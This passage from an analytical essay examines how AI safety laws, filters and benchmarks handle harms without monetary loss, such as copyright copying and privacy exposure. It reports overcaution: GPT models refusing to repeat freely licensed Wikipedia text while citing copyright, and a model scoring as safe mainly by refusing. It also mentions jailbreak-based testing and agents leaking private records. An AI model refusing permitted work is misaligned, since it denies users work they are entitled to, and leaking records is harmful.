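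A narrow definition also keeps attention on the worst dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need developers to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If companies also had to report every time a model reproduced song lyrics, officials might miss a warning about a biological weapon. The European Commission similarly says it reads "fundamental rights" narrowly to avoid a stream of reports that require no action.

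Defenders can also argue that other laws cover smaller harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which address bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. This argument is fairly strong for reproduction, since copyright owners can often sue without proving a loss. It is weaker for exposure, because the woman with the illness may never learn that she has a reason to sue. A duty to report can help people in her position because it doesn't depend on the victim discovering what happened.

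Some critics want stronger laws but don't ask for a wider definition of harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is insufficient, and its main examples are biological threats and cyberattacks. A law that met this criticism could still not cover copying at all.

### Small harms that never add up

The legal scholar Sylvia Lu argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* that algorithmic harms are often small and invisible, so they can accumulate across millions or billions of people while regulators overlook them. She examined laws in the United States, the European Union and Japan and concluded that they either miss certain kinds of harm or fail to consider cumulative effects.

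Two features of the American thresholds keep small harms from adding up. The thresholds combine losses only if they arise from a single incident, and the dollar total includes only damage to property. Suppose a model reveals one private fact about each of 100 million people. If each disclosure reduced the value of someone's property by $20, the losses would total $2 billion, but they might not count together because they did not arise from a single incident. If the disclosures damaged no property, the total would be zero however many people they affected. Legislators could solve the first problem by letting officials combine related incidents, but the second would remain.

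The EU's AI Act has a category, *widespread infringement*, that appears to allow harms to be combined. The Act defines it partly as a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests and occurs in at least three member states at once. Under the European Commission's draft, companies must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The category therefore shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two but does not add to what companies must report.

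Lu proposes stronger individual rights, duties to disclose how AI systems work, and impact assessments that consider compounded harms. Under these measures, no one would have to call a large number of small harms a catastrophe. Someone would still have to decide which small harms to include, since millions of people may also dislike a parody or a hostile review.

Legislators could measure exposure by counting the people affected instead of the money lost. American health privacy rules require hospitals to notify the federal government promptly when a breach affects 500 or more patients, and the patients don't have to show that they lost anything. An AI law could set a much higher threshold and still be easy to apply. Imitation would be harder to count, because people would first have to agree on how closely a story must resemble an author's work to count as imitation.

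## What safety training and tests show about model behaviour

A rule against printing song lyrics has no effect until a developer trains a model to follow it. A developer can include a harm in the written policy but leave it out of the example requests, the scoring of answers, the tests or the separate filter that checks requests and answers.

### From a written rule to a refusal

In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes most of the steps for a filter that checks other models' conversations. The team began with a policy of nine categories, two of which apply whether or not anyone loses anything. One covers unauthorised copying of creative works such as novels and lyrics, and the other covers unauthorised disclosure of personal details, including medical records.

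The team split the policy into narrower topics, collected a few requests for each and had language models write more. Some requests came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the filter would not learn to flag requests just for containing the word "make". Several Qwen models then voted on whether each item was safe, with a small set of human judgements as a reference. The team fine-tuned the filter on more than 1.19 million examples.

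Safety filters can also be used to train models. The Qwen team used its filter, Qwen3Guard, to score a model's answers during *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the filter has no category for an act, this training may not discourage it. Qwen3Guard has no separate category for impersonation or imitating a style, although its "unethical acts" category is broad enough to include some cases.

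When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the filter passed some borderline items it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser versions, and labelled an item "controversial" when those versions classified it differently. Companies that use the filter can treat controversial items as either safe or unsafe. If reciting a song is labelled controversial and building a bomb is labelled unsafe, a company that treats controversial items as safe keeps the rule on bombs but loses much of the rule on copyright.

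Other projects leave these harms out of their training categories. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image filter with about 525,000 training images in ten classes. Sexual images make up 62% of them, and no class covers copyright, privacy or a real person's likeness. The filter might catch a sexual deepfake for its sexual content, but these classes would not train it to detect whether the person shown had consented.

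In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the instructions for writing sample refusals list self-harm, illegal activity, misinformation and incitement to violence as reasons to refuse. Privacy and intellectual property appear only in a list of 14 categories for checking answers. The list of reasons ends with "etc.", so the omission may be only a difference in emphasis.

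Even complete training data would not guarantee the right behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training can lag behind rule changes, no set of examples covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests containing the word "lyrics" might still print a chapter of a novel.

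### Which harms get examples and scores

Published test results often have no category for copyright or privacy. OpenAI's April 2026 results for GPT-5.5 cover nine kinds of disallowed content, including hate, self-harm and violent wrongdoing, and an August update on GPT-5.6 covers eight. Neither has a category for privacy, copyright or impersonation, though some such requests might fall under "nonviolent illicit behavior". OpenAI may also train and test for these harms without including the scores in these results.

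An average can also hide a weak category. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 0.98 out of 1. The score combines five tests, and the institute lists no separate figure for copyright or privacy.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a public dataset for training filters on text and images, contains about 529,000 requests. Copyright infringement accounts for 6.25% of them, personal privacy for 2.25% and plagiarism for 1.4%. If the requests were split evenly among the dataset's 55 narrow classes, each would have less than 2%, so neither copyright nor privacy is short of examples.

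Filters do not clearly neglect copyright when their policies include it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic, reports that the filter Qwen3Guard caught 89% of unsafe answers overall and more than 80% in every category. The estimate for intellectual property was about as uncertain as the one for violent crimes.

### Whether models neglect harms without a loss

If treating harm as loss leaves a gap in training, models should refuse requests that cause a loss more reliably than equally prohibited requests that cause none. The cleanest test would compare requests that break the same rule but differ in whether they cause a loss. For example, researchers could ask for a chapter of a copyrighted book on behalf of someone who was about to buy it or someone who never would, or ask for a person's diagnosis on behalf of their employer or a curious stranger. Published tests mostly compare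 whole categories of harm, which differ in many ways besides whether they involve a loss.

The most detailed recent comparison is *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models with downloadable parameters on 3,489 requests in English and Chinese, covering 34 categories. A language model judged every answer against criteria specific to that request, with exemptions for harmless replies such as general legal information. On a sample of 236 answers, its verdicts agreed with human experts' 95% of the time.

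The table gives the *unsafe rate*, the percentage of answers that broke at least one criterion. The averages weight each model equally, and the request counts are estimates based on the published percentages.

| Category | Requests (approximate) | Average unsafe rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 85 | 36% | 13–52% |
| Tracking, surveillance and doxxing | 62 | 28% | 10–53% |
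| Manipulation, including impersonation | 80 | 26% | 13–59% |
| Property and economic crimes | 131 | 24% | 8–46% |
| Violent crimes | 97 | 21% | 4–40% |
| Sensitive data and inference | 28 | 20% | 7–36% |
| Disclosure of identifying details | 105 | 20% | 5–40% |
| Biological weapons | 58 | 19% | 4–40% |
| Trade secrets | 49 | 17% | 0–45% |

Copyright had the highest unsafe rate of the 34 categories for seven of the 11 models. Only one category, which combines animal abuse with gambling, had a higher average rate, and the difference was small. We would expect this pattern if models neglected harms that deprive no one of anything.

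The privacy results don't fit that explanation. Models failed slightly less often on disclosing identifying details than on theft, fraud and other property crimes. They failed more often on doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) and surveillance than on sensitive data. Doxxing can lead to stalking, so a model that responded mainly to loss should have failed less often on it. Models also did well on trade secrets, which a company still has after someone copies them, though they may lose their commercial value.

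The copyright figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 85 requests, so a typical model's rate could be off by ten percentage points either way. Some of the requests involve getting round copy protection, which can cost the owner a sale. Li and colleagues tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products, and did not test closed models such as Claude or Gemini. The people in the privacy requests were fictional, so those scores measure how readily a model discloses private facts, not how many it has stored.

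The size of the difference also depends on how people ask. Li and colleagues' basic set consists of direct requests and familiar *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. On that set, the average unsafe rate was 22% for intellectual property as a whole, 12% for violent and illegal activities and 8% for privacy. When the researchers hid harmful requests inside elaborate writing or analysis tasks, the rates rose to 49%, 51% and 48%. The difference nearly disappeared because the rates for the other two categories rose more than the rate for intellectual property.

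An earlier test produced a different ranking. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) gave each model 25 requests in each of ten areas. On average, 96% of answers on misinformation were acceptable, compared with 77% on copyright and 24% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras's company sells the testing tool, and 25 requests per area is a small sample, but the difference between the copyright and privacy results is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

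The wording of the rules may explain much of it. Contreras's policy forbids helping anyone impersonate another person without "explicit, verifiable consent", and forbids content falsely attributed to real people. A chatbot usually can't verify consent, and a harmless comic speech for a president might break the rule. The copyright policy is much easier to follow because it directs models to offer a summary instead of the protected text.

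*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also gives little support to the idea that models refuse requests according to whether someone could suffer a loss. Models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of requests for specialised advice, the lowest rate among the 14 categories. Specialised advice includes medical and financial questions, where bad answers can injure people or cost them money.

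### OpenAI's tests of its own rules

OpenAI has a more direct way to check whether its models follow its rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Language models helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking grades every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if its median grade is 6 or 7.

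GPT-4o complied with OpenAI's rules 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from testing older models against rules written after they were trained. Guo and Wolfe think the rest is real. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the tests don't weight rules by importance or by how often the situations they cover come up.

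The tests cover every section of the Model Spec that concerns text, so some of them must deal with the rules on creators' rights and privacy. Both rules are in "Stay in bounds", along with the rules on weapons and other dangerous material. *Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's guide to running the tests, reports one score for the whole section, which was 61% for GPT-4o mini in the sample run. A model could therefore handle requests about weapons better and requests for song lyrics worse without any change in the published score.

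Users of the tests can score each point separately, but each point has fewer than three conversations on average. With three conversations, a single failure lowers a model's score on that point from 100% to 67%. A sample this small can reveal a blatant failure but can't reliably show whether a model follows the rule on creators as well as it follows the rule on weapons.

The tests also leave out images, agentic tasks, and attempts to trick the model, so they don't cover sexual deepfakes or most leaks by agents. Because OpenAI wrote the tests from the Spec's own clauses, they are unlikely to reveal a missing rule, such as one on imitating a living author's style.

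### Other explanations for the pattern

A vague or badly worded rule can lower a model's score even when the model behaves well. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, using other language models as graders. Under one OpenAI rule, models were to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The graders marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR might have saved a life. A grader applying a rule about respecting creators could similarly fail a model for quoting two lines of a poem to discuss them.

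Copyright infringement may also be harder to identify than other harms. A request for bomb-making instructions is suspicious in itself, but reproducing a poem may be lawful or unlawful depending on when the poet died and whether the user has permission. A model that generally follows copyright rules can therefore still miss cases where they apply.

Developers also work hardest on the most serious dangers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company used new training techniques. Developers set this priority by how severe a harm is, not by whether it deprives someone of something. A novelist who loses royalties is deprived of income, but no developer would treat that loss as urgently as an attack on a power grid.

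A model can score well on privacy for reasons other than refusing requests. OpenAI filters GPT-6 Astra's training data to reduce the personal information in it, so the model has less personal information to reveal from memory. Filtering would not help when an agent finds the information in its user's email. Training for one goal can also undermine another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which techniques for improving safety, fairness or privacy consistently made one of the others worse.

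A shortage of training examples could plausibly explain the weakness on copyright, but the evidence is mixed. *SafeAtlas-VL* has nearly three times as many requests on copyright as on personal privacy. Alibaba's filter has a copyright category, yet the company's model Qwen3.6-27B failed on 23% of Li and colleagues' copyright requests and only 4% of those on violent crimes. We can't tell whether a shortage is to blame without knowing how many examples of each kind Alibaba used to train that model.

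The results suggest that many open models are weak on copyright, but not that this is because copying causes no loss. If that were the main reason, the models should have been weak on privacy too.

### Refusing too much

A model trained never to repeat any text would give no unsafe answers on copyright, but it would also refuse to recite Jefferson's candle letter, which nobody owns. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports a similar error in GPT models, which sometimes declined to repeat text from Wikipedia and cited copyright policies. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under the terms of its licence, so the refusals protected no one's rights.

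In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest unsafe rate on copyright, at 13%. But its answers mostly scored below 1.5 out of 3 for usefulness, where a bare refusal scores 1. The researchers suspect that it looks safe partly because it refuses so often. Qwen3.6-27B was considerably more useful and had a lower unsafe rate overall, so developers don't always have to choose between safety and usefulness.

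Tests can lead to the same error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from the previous model's 0.943. OpenAI traced the low score to translations of hateful text, which its policies allow. A developer that used such scores as rewards in training would teach its model to refuse legitimate translations.

Contreras's privacy policy has a similar problem. It forbids revealing identifying information about real people and makes no exception for details they have published themselves. Under a literal reading, a model would fail for giving out the Toronto mayor's office phone number, which OpenAI tells its models to provide. Qwen3Guard's policy avoids this by covering only "unauthorized" disclosure, although the filter still has to determine what the mayor has authorised.

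Models also need examples of harmless questions that appear to ask for private information. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses data about the boundary between requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. The data include 85 items in a category called "privacy public" and 85 in "privacy fictional", but 2,590 on figurative language. Figurative questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, are a well-known cause of mistaken refusals. Questions about public officials may cause fewer mistakes, but a developer would not learn much from 85 examples about which details of an official's life are public.

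### Disclosures that an agent cannot undo

Mistakes by AI agents show why deprivation is a poor guide to whether a harm can be undone. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to tidy its shared folders, and the agent deletes a patient's record. The hospital has lost the record, but its staff may be able to restore it from a backup. If the agent instead emails the record to a mailing list, the hospital still has it. The staff can ask the recipients to delete the email, but they can't make anyone who has read it forget the diagnosis.

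OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on avoiding accidental "data-destructive actions". An agent that never deleted anything could score perfectly on a test for such actions while sending private files to the wrong people. In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives models broader guidance to minimise irreversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the task and prefer reversible approaches. Emailing the diagnosis clearly goes against that guidance, even though it destroys no data.

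Some disclosures are also harder to reverse than others. A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way a bank replaces a leaked card number. Agents that guard card numbers especially well, as those in the AgentCIScope tests did, may prevent fraud while still exposing facts that nobody can change.

The GPT-5.5 card also covers asking users for confirmation when an agent operates a computer. Confirmation gives the user a chance to notice that a message is going to the wrong people. It does less to protect someone outside the conversation, such as the woman with the illness. If her employer's agent asks whether to send her diagnosis to a colleague, the employer can approve without asking her.
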